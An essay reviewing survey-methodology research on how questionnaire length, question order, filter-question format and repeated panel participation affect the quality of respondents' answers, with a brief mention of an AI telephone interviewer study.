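In Bangladesh, Rahman, Bloem and Bellemare (2025), in *Survey ordering and the measurement of welfare*, moved a set of questions by about an hour and found hardly any change. Their interviews took about 75 minutes, and 99% of the 3,931 respondents were women. Interviewers asked whether the family owned each of 41 types of household asset. A random half of the respondents got these questions about 5 minutes into the interview, and the rest got them about 70 minutes in.

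People who got the module early reported 0.155 more assets, compared with an average of 11.58. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% fewer assets to 3.1% more, so the delay is unlikely to have reduced the number reported by more than about 3%. The total value of the assets was about 9% higher in the early group. That estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, but a loss of that size would matter to anyone measuring poverty.

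Rahman and colleagues registered their main analysis in advance and later looked at three subgroups. In households with more than four members, respondents asked early reported 2.4% more assets and a total value about 23% higher. Respondents with less than six years of schooling reported 3.3% more assets when asked early, but the difference in value was not significant. Among respondents who weren't the head of their household, the value was about 14% higher when they were asked early. The paper reports this last result as significant at the 0.1% level in the text but only at the 10% level in the accompanying table.

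Three subgroups and three outcomes make nine tests. The 23% difference in value for larger households would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests, but the result for less-educated respondents would not. Household size also mattered in Ethiopia, where asking early added 0.46 food groups among mothers in larger households but only 0.07 in smaller ones. The pattern is probably not due to chance, since it appears in two countries with different questions. Women in large families may be interrupted more often, or have more possessions and meals to keep track of.

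The early group in Bangladesh was asked about assets almost immediately, so some of them may still have been settling in, like the respondents in Frank Andrews's analysis. Any assets they forgot as a result could have cancelled out, in the comparison, those the late group forgot because they were tired. Rahman and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no record of what families owned.

The other null result comes from western Kenya. Laajaj and Macours (2019), in *Measuring Skills in Developing Countries*, gave 937 farmers an interview of about 2.5 hours, with three modules in random order. One tested reasoning, memory, arithmetic and reading, one asked farmers how far they agreed with statements about their own character, and one tested their knowledge of farming. Jeong and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues report that this study found no effect of interview length, although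 Rahman and colleagues note that it was designed mainly to test how reliable the questions were.

The Canadians did worse on financial questions that came late, but they answered without an interviewer in front of them, while the Kenyan farmers had one for most of the tests. The Kenyan experiment was also fairly small. If about 310 farmers got each module first and another 310 got it last, a difference of less than about a fifth of a standard deviation, or 3 points on an IQ scale, would often go undetected. Some of the measures were also noisy and could easily hide a modest decline in care. When the farmers took the same tests again three weeks later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.83 for the reasoning and schooling tests but only 0.31 for farming knowledge.

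### What the questions asked for

| Experiment | Who answered | What they reported | Change in position | Result when later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues | About 5,600 adults, Liberia and Malawi | Purchases, possessions, transfers | Up to about 30 minutes | 26–64% fewer items per hour in four of five open lists, 10–19% fewer in four of nine fixed lists |
| Ambler and colleagues | One adult per household, Ghana | Jobs of 4,252 relatives | One place down the list | 2.2% fewer jobs |
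| Abay and colleagues | 1,109 mothers, Ethiopia, by phone | Foods eaten the day before | About 15 minutes | 8.4% fewer food groups |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3,931 adults, Bangladesh | 41 types of asset | About 65 minutes | 1.3% fewer assets, not significant |
| Laajaj and Macours | 937 farmers, Kenya | Test answers, self-ratings | Order of three long modules | No effect found |

Low statistical power can't explain the result in Bangladesh. If the number of assets reported there had fallen as fast as the number of foods did in Liberia and Malawi, the late group would have reported about 1.5 fewer assets, nearly ten times the observed difference.

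The type of question is a better explanation. In Liberia and Malawi, an extra hour lowered reports of durable goods by 0.1 percentage points from an average of 17.6%, and that estimate was not significant either. Where the two studies asked about similar things, they got similar results. Jeong and colleagues, however, see a loss across nearly all topics, because most of their estimates are negative, even for things that are easy to remember. The livestock results give this interpretation some support, but those for durable goods and farm tools give it very little.

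Most people know whether they own a bicycle without thinking back over the past month. Respondents who owned one could still have saved time by denying it, because in Bangladesh every "yes" led to two more questions, about the asset's value and who owned it. After an hour of questions, most apparently said "yes" anyway.

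## Do shorter questionnaires get better answers?

Shortening a questionnaire, unlike moving a question within it, can change who answers as well as how they answer. People often hear how long a survey will take, or see how thick it is, before they decide whether to take part. Fewer people tend to accept the longer version, and those who do may be unusually patient.

A long survey can hide a real loss of quality if it puts off the people who skip the most questions. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 people to a short version of a survey and 1,000 similar people to a long one (the numbers are invented). In each group, 340 patient people would answer at either length, and they skip 3 questions each in the short version. Another 40 would answer only the short version, and they skip 10 each, which brings its average to 3.7. If the patient people skip an average of 3.7 questions in the long version,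 the two versions look equally good, even though patient people skip almost a quarter more questions in the long one.

The placement of the extra questions also matters. If they come after the question a researcher cares about, they can affect its answer only by changing how long people expect the questionnaire to be. If they come before it, they change both the questionnaire's length and the question's position.

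### Long versions against longer ones

In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson and colleagues (2025) sent the European Social Survey to 4,000 randomly chosen households in Austria. Half got the full 274 questions and half got 182. The invitation letters gave the length as 50 or 35 minutes, but people took about 10 minutes longer on average. They answered without an interviewer, online at first and on paper if they hadn't responded after about three weeks. Every household got €5 in advance, and anyone who finished got a voucher for €10 or €25.

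The response rate was 38% for the shorter version and 34% for the longer one. Among those who started online, 13% quit the shorter version and 12% quit the longer one. The two groups of respondents were similar in age, sex, education and employment, and both included too few young adults and people born abroad. Hanson and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the answers.

| Indicator | Shorter version | Longer version |
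|---|---|---|
| Questions skipped, out of 121 | 3.20 | 3.38 |
| Variation in 21 ratings of personal values | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between two opposed statements | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Consistency of trust ratings, online (maximum 1) | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| Consistency of trust ratings, on paper (maximum 1) | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| Agreed to further contact | 58% | 57% |

The opposed statements were that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, and that the respondent would be ashamed of a gay relative. Careless answers would weaken the correlation between the two, but the correlation was slightly stronger in the longer version.

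Some of these results are weaker evidence than they look. The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 fewer skipped questions in the longer version to 1.1 more, so the extra length could have increased skipping by a third without the experiment detecting it. The trust questions normally come early in the European Social Survey, before the modules that the short version left out, so fatigue from those modules could hardly have affected the answers.

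The values ratings are a better test because they came in the final section, after up to 92 extra questions in the longer version. The results make it unlikely that variation fell by more than about 2%. However, each statement appeared separately with its own scale, and people are probably less tempted to repeat an answer in that format than in a grid.

Sandelin got a similar result in Gothenburg, Sweden, with 8,000 residents and questionnaires of 149 or 205 questions. Both groups were told the questionnaire would take half an hour. The response rate was 48.5% for the shorter questionnaire and 45.8% for the longer, and the whole difference came from people who answered on paper. They could see that one booklet had 12 pages and the other 16, while people who went online saw the same announced time for both versions. With the longer version, the response rate fell from 56% to 51% among people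 aged 50 to 64 and from 38% to 34% among those under 30, but didn't fall among those aged 30 to 49.

The answers in the longer version were apparently no worse. People left about the same share of questions blank in both versions. Sandelin also found that reported household income, which takes some effort to work out, was as strongly related to restaurant visits, life satisfaction and living with a partner in the longer version as in the shorter one. But restaurant visits and life satisfaction are only weakly related to income even when people answer carefully, so a modest rise in careless answers would barely change the result.

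Both experiments compared a long questionnaire with an even longer one, so any decline in the first half hour would have affected both versions. A larger contrast can have a larger effect, at least on participation. Hanson and colleagues cite a web survey that had a response rate of 31% with 91 items and 19% with 359. They also cite a postal survey in which people left 6% of questions blank in a 15-page version and 10% in a 24-page version, although the longer version may have included more of the questions that people tend to skip.

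### Telephone interviews of up to an hour

Roberts, Eva and colleagues (2010), in *Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length*, found signs of poorer answers in longer interviews. Interviewers in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland offered people an interview of 60, 45 or 30 minutes. After the 30-minute interview, they asked people to do another half hour, either immediately or at a separate appointment.

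The researchers compared answers to 46 questions about wellbeing, which came after 141 other questions in the 60-minute interview and after 86 in the 45-minute one. For the 30-minute group, they analysed only people who did the second half at a separate appointment, where the wellbeing questions came after 36 others. Despite its title, the study is therefore mostly an experiment on question position.

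People in the 60-minute group were more likely to choose the first or last point on a rating scale. On scales with labels only at the ends, their score for choosing the first point was 0.14 (on an index from 0 to 1), compared with 0.11 in the 45-minute group and 0.10 in the 30-minute group. For the last point, the scores were 0.19, 0.17 and 0.15. Roberts and colleagues interpret this as weak satisficing, and suggest that people chose the last point because they had heard it most recently.

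The other indicators don't fit a general decline. The three groups were equally likely to repeat the same rating, and "don't know" answers were rare in all of them. People in the 30-minute group chose the midpoint more often, which the researchers had expected of tired respondents.

The 30-minute group might also have differed for reasons other than fatigue. These people had already done one interview, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that they may have given more neutral answers the second time out of politeness. They were also less healthy: 53% reported good or very good health, compared with 67% in the 60-minute group. Healthy people may truthfully give more extreme answers to questions about wellbeing. Adjusting for health and other characteristics shrank the differences, but the 30-minute group still chose the midpoint significantly more often. The 60-minute group still chose the first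 and last points significantly more often on scales with labels only at the ends, but not on fully labelled scales.

Comparing the 60-minute group with the 45-minute group avoids the problem of the second interview. Only one summary measure differed significantly between them, the tendency to choose the first point on scales with labelled ends, so the extra 55 questions made little difference. Roberts and colleagues' main conclusion in a summary for general readers is that answer quality was lower late in the interview, but in their discussion they describe the support for this as "only partial".

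Splitting the interview in two had mixed effects on participation. In Switzerland, 50% of people completed the first half hour, compared with 38% who completed the full hour in one go, but only 27% completed both halves. Splitting also produced fewer complete interviews in Poland, but slightly more in Germany and Hungary.

### Half an hour on the phone in Malawi

Guidelines for phone surveys in poorer countries often recommend no more than 20 minutes. Torrisi, Banda and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Recommended Duration of Interviews Conducted by Mobile Phone*, tested this advice by randomly assigning nearly 2,500 people in Malawi to interviews of 10, 20 or 30 minutes. All three versions ended with questions about whether the respondent's parents were alive, and how old they were or when they had died. These questions therefore came later in the longer interviews, which should have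 made fatigue easier to detect.

Almost everyone cooperated, whatever the interview's length. RaMMPS's *Mortality data collection via mobile phone surveys* (2024), a report by the project that ran the trial, gives cooperation rates of 96.2%, 94.7% and 94.0% from the shortest interview to the longest. Of those who began, 99.1%, 98.0% and 97.3% finished.

One of the quality checks was age heaping, the tendency to round ages to numbers ending in 0 or 5. A respondent who wants to finish might say her mother is 60 or 65 rather than work out that she is 63. The usual measure, the Whipple index, is 100 when a fifth of the ages end in 0 or 5, as they would without rounding, and 500 when all of them do. Heaping was no worse in the longer interviews, and missing answers generally didn't increase. Reports of the mother's age at death were more reliable in the longer versions. RaMMPS suggests that a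 longer interview leaves room for more follow-up questions and checks. Because there were several indicators, one favourable difference could also be due to chance.

The trial could easily have missed a small loss. With about 830 people in each group, a rise in missing answers from 10% to 12%, for example, would usually not be statistically significant. Even so, the result contrasts with the Ethiopian phone survey, in which mothers reported about 8% fewer food groups when the questions came 15 minutes later. *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* discusses both experiments and points out that remembering what one has eaten is mentally demanding. People are much more likely to forget a snack than whether their parents are alive.

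### Does anyone notice careless answers?

People in the Austrian and Gothenburg studies answered without an interviewer, yet the researchers found no clear loss of quality, so an interviewer can't be the only thing that keeps people careful. Hanson and colleagues suggest that their payments, academic branding and simple questionnaire may help explain why their results were better than those of some earlier studies.

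Rewards and penalties can affect carelessness. Gibson and Bowling studied them alongside length in *The Effects of Questionnaire Length and Behavioral Consequences on Careless Responding*. In one study, students who answered carefully could enter a draw for a gift card, and in another, careless students faced a possible penalty. According to Wright State University's account, Bowling said there was some evidence that such incentives work, and Gibson said they reduce careless answers "up to a point". Gibson's main lesson was that data quality suffered most when students answered online. If a prize draw can make people more careful, at least some carelessness comes from unwillingness to make an effort, and two surveys of the same length could get quite different answers.

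In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) had an AI interviewer call 104 members of a US survey panel in April 2025 and randomly gave those who picked up a survey of either 123 or 46 questions. Of the 41 people who answered at least one question, 30 finished. The completion rate was 57% for the long version, which implies roughly 90% for the short one if the two groups were about the same size. Among the 24 people who later discussed the experience with a human interviewer, those who had taken the short version were more positive.

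Leybzon and colleagues' small test suggests that length may affect whether people stay on the line with an AI interviewer, but they didn't compare the quality of long and short interviews. They noticed a couple of people trying to give the same answer to a series of questions without hearing each one in full. They suspect that people feel less accountable to a machine than to a person, although they had no human-run interviews for comparison.

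### No safe number of minutes

None of these experiments supports a single maximum length. Members of two German online panels told Revilla and Hoehne that a survey should ideally take 10 to 15 minutes and at most 20 to 28, but people's preferences don't show when their answers get worse. The 20-minute limit for phone surveys came from practice, and the Malawi trial found no drop in quality at 30 minutes. In Austria, people who spent about an hour on the longer version did not give clearly worse answers than those who spent 45 minutes on the shorter one. But in the Canadian online survey, which took about 20 minutes, people did clearly worse on financial questions near the end.

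To find a general limit on length, researchers would have to test many lengths with the same questions and see quality fall at about the same point for different topics and groups of people. The experiments so far compare two or three lengths each, and the order experiments suggest that answers to hard questions get worse much sooner than answers to easy ones. Someone who cuts a well-designed survey from an hour to 45 minutes can expect a few more people to take part, but probably not much better answers.

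## Is the cause tiredness, boredom or learned shortcuts?

The best remedy for poor answers depends on their cause, and shortening the survey is only one option. A break might help someone who is tired, but it won't do much for someone who has learned that answering "no" makes the survey shorter. The threshold account of the Canadian results leaves the cause open, since either tiredness or boredom could lead people to choose "don't know".

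### What each explanation predicts

Tiredness in the strict sense is a fall in mental capacity. One account, ego depletion, treats self-control as a limited supply of energy. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* adds another mechanism: the processing units that handle demanding work weaken the longer they are in use. If capacity falls, a respondent can't answer as well at item 95 as at item 5, however much she wants to.

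Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, argue that effort can decline without any mental resource running out. The mental systems people need for careful work can handle only a few tasks at once, so using them for a survey has an opportunity cost, the value of their best alternative use. People feel this opportunity cost as effort, which leads them to put less into the task. The alternative can be as simple as daydreaming, an example that *Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, takes from the model. Daydreaming is always available and immediately pleasant, and a hard question leaves less room for it than an easy one.

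Suppose answering carefully is worth 5 points to a respondent at the start, because she is curious and wants to help, and daydreaming is worth 3. After sixty similar questions, careful answering is worth only 2 to her, so her mind wanders. A bonus worth 2 points for accurate answers would raise that to 4, and she would answer carefully again. If her capacity had fallen instead, the bonus would make her try harder without making her answers much more accurate. A voucher for finishing wouldn't help in either case, since she would get it for careless answers too.

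*When do we experience effort?* criticizes the opportunity-cost account, rejecting the idea that the feeling of effort is a signal of cost. That criticism is about the feeling, so people could still put less effort into a survey because something else seems more worthwhile.

A learned shortcut is knowledge, so it should persist after a rest. Someone who has learned that "no" skips the follow-up questions should still remember this next month and answer "no" from the first question of a similar survey.

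| | If capacity has fallen | If motivation has fallen | If people have learned shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a break | Answers recover | Answers recover if the task seems fresh again | No recovery |
| With a reward for accuracy | Little change | Answers recover | Some recovery if someone checks the answers |
| At the start of the next survey | Good answers | Good answers if interest has returned | Poor answers |
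| Questions that suffer most | Difficult ones | Dull or difficult ones | Ones where a certain answer saves time |

Tiredness and boredom should both worsen answers to difficult questions, so we can't tell from the Canadian losses on financial questions which is the cause. Offering a reward is a better test than giving a break, because a break could restore interest as well as capacity.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Knowing that "no" saves time won't lead a respondent to give a false answer unless she wants to save time, and she may want to because she is tired or bored.

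### When "yes" costs time

Researchers can control whether respondents learn, in time to use it, that a false "no" to a filter question shortens the survey. In the interleafed format, the follow-ups come straight after each filter. Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, give an example about work. A respondent who says she has had a full-time job must then say when she held the most recent one, how many hours a week she worked and in what industry. When the next filter asks about part-time jobs, she can guess that a "yes" will bring more questions. In the grouped format, she answers the filters about full-time work, part-time work and self-employment before she hears any follow-ups, so she learns the pattern too late to use it.

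Early experiments with mental health questions found fewer "yes" answers to later filters in the interleafed format. But people might have said "no" to avoid talking about depression rather than to finish sooner. In *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011) therefore used mostly topics that few people would find sensitive. The format still generally made a difference. The difference grew as people answered more filters, as one would expect if they were learning, and it was larger when the follow-ups were harder.

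Kreuter and colleagues checked some answers against outside information and were surprised to find no evidence that answers to the filters were more accurate in the grouped format, even though it produced more "yes" answers. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people have had a part-time job. In the interleafed format, 50 say "yes", all truthfully, so 10 answers are wrong. In the grouped format, 60 say "yes". Every answer is right if the extra ten people have had such a job, but 20 answers are wrong if they never had one, even though the total is correct. People tend to agree with yes-or-no questions regardless of content, so the second possibility was a serious one.

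Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* by linking answers from a German telephone survey to administrative records. The survey had 18 filters about clothes, jobs and sources of income, with four follow-ups for each "yes". The records strongly supported the idea that people in the interleafed format had falsely said "no", and gave less support to the idea that people in the grouped format had falsely said "yes". Eckman and colleagues call this the first clear evidence that grouping gives more accurate answers, but they also found that the underreporting does not always occur. The Bangladeshi respondents who kept reporting their possessions after an hour of questions may be another exception.

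Learning explains this pattern better than tiredness does. Tiredness could in principle produce it, because people in the interleafed format have answered more questions by the time they reach a given filter. For someone in the German survey who said "yes" to half the filters, the tenth filter would be the tenth question in the grouped format but about the twenty-eighth in the interleafed one. But eighteen extra questions about clothes and jobs take only a few minutes, which seems too little to exhaust anybody.

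### Saving effort without the shortcut

Grouping the filters removes the shortcut but doesn't motivate people to answer the follow-ups. In the experiment by Kreuter and colleagues, more follow-up answers were missing in the grouped format. In the German survey, a respondent who has truthfully said "yes" nine times faces 36 follow-ups in a row and can still save effort by answering them badly or not at all.

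Smartphones provide a similar case, since small screens and slow loading make every question more of a nuisance. *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of her research, describes an experiment in which smartphone users said "yes" to filters as often as other respondents did but gave worse follow-up answers, especially in the grouped format. If people were just applying a rule that "no" is quicker, blocking the rule should have solved the problem. They seem instead to have wanted to do less work and used whatever means they had.

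Some of the missing follow-up answers may come from difficulty rather than unwillingness. *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, based on parts of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, found signs that the grouped format is mentally harder for respondents, who may have to think again about a purchase they mentioned several minutes earlier.

If low motivation leads people to take shortcuts, those who were most reluctant to take part should take them most often. Bach and colleagues tested this with four datasets from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. They estimated how likely each person had been to respond to the survey and compared the effect of filter format on reluctant and willing respondents. They found only limited evidence that reluctant people misreported more. This counts somewhat against the motivation explanation, but people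 who are reluctant to start a survey may not be impatient once they begin. A busy person, for example, may put off an interview for weeks and then answer it carefully.

The prediction that shortcuts outlast rest also has little support. Bach and Eckman (2018), in *Motivated misreporting in web panels*, found the filter effect in two consecutive months of a Dutch panel, but no sign that it was worse in the second month.

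### Ten calls later, the same questions

Jeong and colleagues' phone interviews in Liberia and Malawi come closer to separating learning from the other explanations. Interviewers called the same people every two months for 30 to 40 minutes and asked many of the same questions each time. The researchers started to vary the question order only in the last two or three rounds, when the Liberian respondents were on about their eighth call and the Malawians on about their eleventh. They put the sections on spending and transfers together at either the very beginning or the very end of the call, with either one first, which made four possible orders. The analysis covers 1,762 interviews with 780 people.

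Jeong and colleagues reasoned that these people had already had every chance to learn which answers led to follow-ups, so if shortcuts were the cause, they would take them wherever a question appeared. But for some questions, position did matter. People reported fewer foods, other everyday purchases and purchases on credit when the questions came later. The researchers took this as a sign that the mental burden of the interview was the cause.

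The results are less consistent than this summary suggests. After a correction for the number of tests, only three of the nine estimates were significant at the 10% level, and only the food estimate was significant at a stricter level. In four of the nine, people reported slightly more, not less, when asked later.

The hourly figures also need scaling down. The estimate for credit purchases implies that an extra hour would remove 122% of them, which is impossible. The start of those questions varied by only about ten minutes, which gives an estimated loss of about a fifth. For food, the estimated loss is nearly half per hour, but the start of the spending section shifted by at most 11 minutes, which gives a loss of about 9%. That is still large for such a short delay, and it is the most convincing result in the phone experiment.

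Even if we accept the decline, it doesn't show that mental burden is the cause. The experiment makes it unlikely that people said "no" more often late in a call because they had only just learned that "yes" leads to more questions. But they may have known this already and used the knowledge only when they became impatient. A woman on her tenth call may know that each food she mentions brings questions about how much the household spent on it. She puts up with them at minute 4, but by minute 15 her children are hungry and she leaves out the eggs, although she remembers them and has learned nothing new since the call began.

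Jeong and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their paper that fatigue itself might make people more likely to take shortcuts. This should happen if the opportunity-cost account is right, because the value of doing something else can rise during a call while the respondent's knowledge of the questionnaire stays the same. The experiment also can't detect people who take the same shortcuts throughout the call, since they would report too little at every position. The researchers couldn't look for a decline from one round to the next either, because they couldn't have separated it from real changes in people's lives over the two years.

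The researchers find evidence of shortcuts in the in-person interviews. If failing memory were the only cause, people should leave out easily forgotten purchases much more often than livestock or durable goods, but the researchers see a decline in nearly all categories. However, reports of durable goods hardly fell, which weakens the case for shortcuts, because respondents had to say what these goods were worth and would have saved time by denying that they owned them.

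One version of the questionnaire does give a hint that respondents learned shortcuts. Each transfer that a respondent reported receiving led to five more questions, such as who sent it and how much it was worth, while each food led to only two. Reports of transfers received also fell more than twice as fast as reports of foods. But the two topics also differed in how the interviewer asked about them and in how easy they are to remember, which could also explain the faster fall.

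Jeong and colleagues conclude that mental burden and shortcuts may both play a part, but that they have no definitive evidence on either. This conclusion is better than the less cautious one in the abstract of their published article, which mentions only mental burden, as a possible "key driver".

### Practice and the interviewer

Faster answers don't need a remedy if they come only from practice. In that case, speed should improve most near the beginning and then level off, as looking times did in the eye-tracking study, and accuracy should stay the same. But practice can't explain why people fail to mention food they have eaten. The phone respondents in Liberia and Malawi had more practice with their questions than almost any survey respondent gets, and they still reported fewer foods later in a call.

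Respondents can also become practised and bored at the same time. According to *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement*, the opportunity-cost model predicts that people expect less benefit from full attention as they gain experience with a task. A respondent may therefore speed up at first because she has become skilled, and then speed up further because the task no longer seems worth much thought.

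In interviews, the person asking the questions may be tired too. Jeong and colleagues point out that they can't separate the interviewer's fatigue from the respondent's, because both begin and end the interview together. After two hours, an interviewer may read a list of foods too fast or accept "nothing else" without waiting. Interviewers also have more chance to learn shortcuts than any respondent, because they go through the same filter questions with dozens of people. In a chapter of Engel's *Survey Measurements* (2015), Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman suggest that interviewers, like respondents, might want to shorten the interview, and so draw out or record inaccurate answers.

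Interviewers clearly affect answer quality, but this doesn't show whether they were tired. *Does Survey Duration Affect Data Quality* (2026), a set of slides about 3,126 household interviews in Ethiopia, attributes a significant part of the differences in quality to how the 47 interviewers worked. The slides also give the best length for a module as about 3 minutes early in the interview and 4.5 minutes late. Those figures match a model that ignores the interviewer and the module's topic. The researchers prefer a model that includes both, and its coefficients imply about 16 minutes early and just over 1 minute late. Because the recommended lengths differ so much between models and the modules weren't in random order, the study is poor evidence about fatigue in either interviewers or respondents. The slides list mental burden, motivation and interviewer behaviour among the causes that still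 need investigation.

One way to isolate the interviewer's effect is to time the parts of an interview that require no answer. Bergmann and Bristle (2016) time the section introductions in a large European survey of older people to study how each interviewer's reading changes over the weeks of fieldwork. Another way is to compare interviews at different times of day, since the interviewer may be on her third household while the respondent is fresh. In Ghana, the loss of reported jobs was no steeper in interviews held later in the day. Web surveys have no interviewer, but the Canadian respondents still did worse on late questions, and the Dutch panel members still gave fewer "yes" answers when follow-ups came straight after each filter. The interviewer's fatigue may add to the loss in long interviews, but it can't be the general cause.

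### Which explanation fits which loss

Practice is enough to explain faster answers unless they are too fast for anyone to have read the question, or other signs of quality fall too. The missing "yes" answers to filter questions come mainly from learned shortcuts, since grouping the filters removes much of the loss and the German records show that many "no" answers were false. People still need a reason to use these shortcuts, most likely impatience.

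The Canadian "don't know" answers suggest a loss of motivation. Twenty minutes of questions about cash and cards is less demanding than an ordinary morning's work, and is unlikely to have left people unable to work out whether $100 grows at 2% interest. Prize draws and penalties made some students more careful, which also suggests that motivation was the problem.

The tests in western Kenya are the most direct evidence on mental capacity, because they measured reasoning and memory. The researchers found no drop in scores when the tests came last, though they could have missed a small one. The British respondents had as much to say about unemployment after 73 minutes as after 37, so they also seem to have kept their ability to think, at least about a subject many of them cared about.

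Tiredness could still explain why respondents left out foods and purchases in the long interviews in Liberia and Malawi. Remembering a month of shopping takes mental effort, so a modest loss of capacity could matter there even if it has no visible effect on a reasoning test. But a respondent who was not tired but wanted the interview to end would leave out the same things, so changing the order of the questions can't distinguish the two explanations.

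## How do answers change when the same people are surveyed again and again?

Surveying the same people repeatedly can help separate tiredness, which should pass after a night's sleep, from boredom and learned shortcuts, which may last longer. Panel members answer a new survey every few weeks or months, often for years. Experience sampling studies usually last only a week or two but prompt people several times a day.

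### Panels that run for years

The Dutch LISS panel recruits its members from a random sample of households, sends them at least one online survey a month and pays them €15 an hour. In *Straightlining in Web survey panels over time*, Schonlau and Toepoel (2015) looked at ten grids that members answered once a year for six or seven years. They sorted the grids by whether a sincere person could plausibly give the same answer to every item, as someone who isn't religious might on a list of religious beliefs. Hardly anyone would sincerely give the same rating, on an 11-point scale, for their confidence in the Dutch parliament, the United Nations and 14 other institutions.

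In the first year, between 14.5% and 46.2% of members straightlined on the grids where identical answers were plausible (the abstract gives 15–40%). On the other grids, fewer than 2% did. The table shows six of the ten.

| Grid | Identical answers plausible? | First year | Fourth year | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in 16 institutions | No | 1.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Liking for complex problems, some items reversed | No | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
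| Health | No | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Attendance at films, plays and other events | Yes | 14.5% | 19.5% | 20.9% |
| Religious beliefs | Yes | 26.5% | 28.1% | 31.5% |
| Income | Yes | 46.2% | 49.8% | 45.2% |

Straightlining on the confidence grid tripled, with most of the rise in the first three years, but about 97% of members still gave varied answers at the end. On the religion and leisure grids, some of the increase may reflect real changes in people's lives, since they may have lost their faith or gone out less over those years.

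The income grid shows how one shortcut can replace another. The share of members who left it blank jumped from under 4% in the second year to 17% in the third and stayed there. Straightlining then fell in the fifth and sixth years. Schonlau and Toepoel see leaving the grid blank as another form of satisficing. Because the jump was sudden, a change in how the panel presented the questions could also explain it.

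Members also rated most of the surveys they took, using the same evaluation questions each time, so some had answered these questions dozens of times. Straightlining on them rose to around 8% over about four years, then dipped. Schonlau and Toepoel suggest that people answer tedious questions less carefully as the novelty of being a panel member wears off.

### What people learn from being asked

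Repeated surveys can also change what people know. In *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning*, Toepoel, Das and van Soest (2009) asked 2,809 members of the newly launched LISS panel nine yes-or-no questions about food infections and pensions in their first questionnaire. They asked the same questions of 981 members of an older panel, who had been answering weekly surveys for nearly seven years on average.

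The veterans finished the questionnaire in 436 seconds on average, and the beginners in 576. The two groups gave nearly the same answers about their attitudes, their behaviour and whether they had retired, and differed only on what they knew. About 25% of the veterans said they knew what campylobacter (a bacterium that causes diarrhoea) was, compared with 14% of the beginners, and about 40% of the veterans had heard of a Dutch foundation that promotes pension awareness, compared with 22% of the beginners.

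The difference depended on how many times a veteran had answered exactly the same question before, not on years of membership. Some veterans may have looked up campylobacter after an earlier survey, and others may only have recognised the word. In either case, earlier surveys changed their answers without reducing their effort, which is a form of panel conditioning.

The comparison is a weak test of careless answering, though. If 5% of the veterans had clicked at random on a yes-or-no question to which 60% would otherwise say "yes", the share saying "yes" would have fallen only to 59.5%.

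In *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study*, Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of low effort by comparing three groups who had joined the German GESIS Panel at different times. The most experienced members were 6 percentage points more likely to speed through the questions than the least experienced, and they more often refused to answer sensitive questions. But experienced members were faster even after the researchers accounted for speeding, which suggests that some of their speed came from practice.

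The researchers found no significant differences in "don't know" answers, uniform ratings or choosing the first or middle option. Experienced members were also no more likely to answer filter questions in a way that avoided the follow-ups. These results may not contradict the rise in straightlining on the LISS panel, because that rise was at most three percentage points on grids where identical answers were implausible, and a comparison of groups could easily miss a change that small.

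### Who is left in the panel

Dropout can hide a decline in answer quality because the people who leave a panel are often the ones who were giving poor answers. In an invented example, a panel starts with 800 patient members and 200 impatient ones. In the first year, 1% of the patient members and 5% of the impatient ones straightline on a grid, or 1.8% overall. By the fourth year, both groups are twice as likely to straightline, so the overall rate would be 3.6% if everyone had stayed. But if all the impatient members have left, the researcher sees a rate of 2%, and the panel's answers look almost as good as they did at the start.

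Dissatisfied people seem to leave more readily. Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis (2025), in *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel*, followed 11,976 members of a British panel until they first ignored an invitation, if they ever did. People were more likely to ignore an invitation after a longer survey or one they had enjoyed less. The panel's managers also remove members who fail quality checks, so a study of its longest-serving members would include few of the worst respondents.

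In the LISS data, changes in who was on the panel may have hidden part of the rise in straightlining. On a second grid about politics, straightlining rose from 1.1% in the first year to 4.0% in the seventh, a little less than fourfold. After Schonlau and Toepoel adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, the odds rose about sixfold. (Odds and percentages are almost the same for rare events, so the two increases can be compared.) The adjustment made the rise steeper on all six grids where identical answers were implausible. That would happen if the panel had gradually gained a larger share of people who seldom straightline, such as older members.

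Adjusting for such characteristics only partly solves the problem, because patience isn't among them. Researchers can also follow only the people who stay. In the invented panel, they would find that straightlining among patient members had doubled from 1% to 2%, but they couldn't tell how the others would have answered if they had stayed.

### Experiments inside panels

Random assignment deals with dropout better, because it lets researchers compare people who have been in a study for the same time but have answered different questions. *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) used it to separate learning how surveys work from learning what particular questions ask. About 880 people got the same six questions, on topics such as housing and crime, in each of six survey waves. Another 880 answered questions on other subjects in the first five waves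 and got those six questions only in the last. By then both groups had taken the same number of surveys, so the main difference between them was familiarity with the six questions. Within each group, half took a survey every month and half about every three months.

The researchers measured satisficing, or taking shortcuts when answering, by randomly giving each person one of two versions of each question. Suppose 40% of people choose an answer when it comes first in the list and 30% choose it when it comes last. The two groups are otherwise alike, so the order must account for the 10-point gap. If people take more shortcuts in later waves, the gap should grow.

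In every wave, people avoided effort by favouring the first option, agreeing with statements or saying "don't know", often enough to change some results by 15% or more. They did so no more often in later waves than in earlier ones, and the interval between surveys made no difference either.

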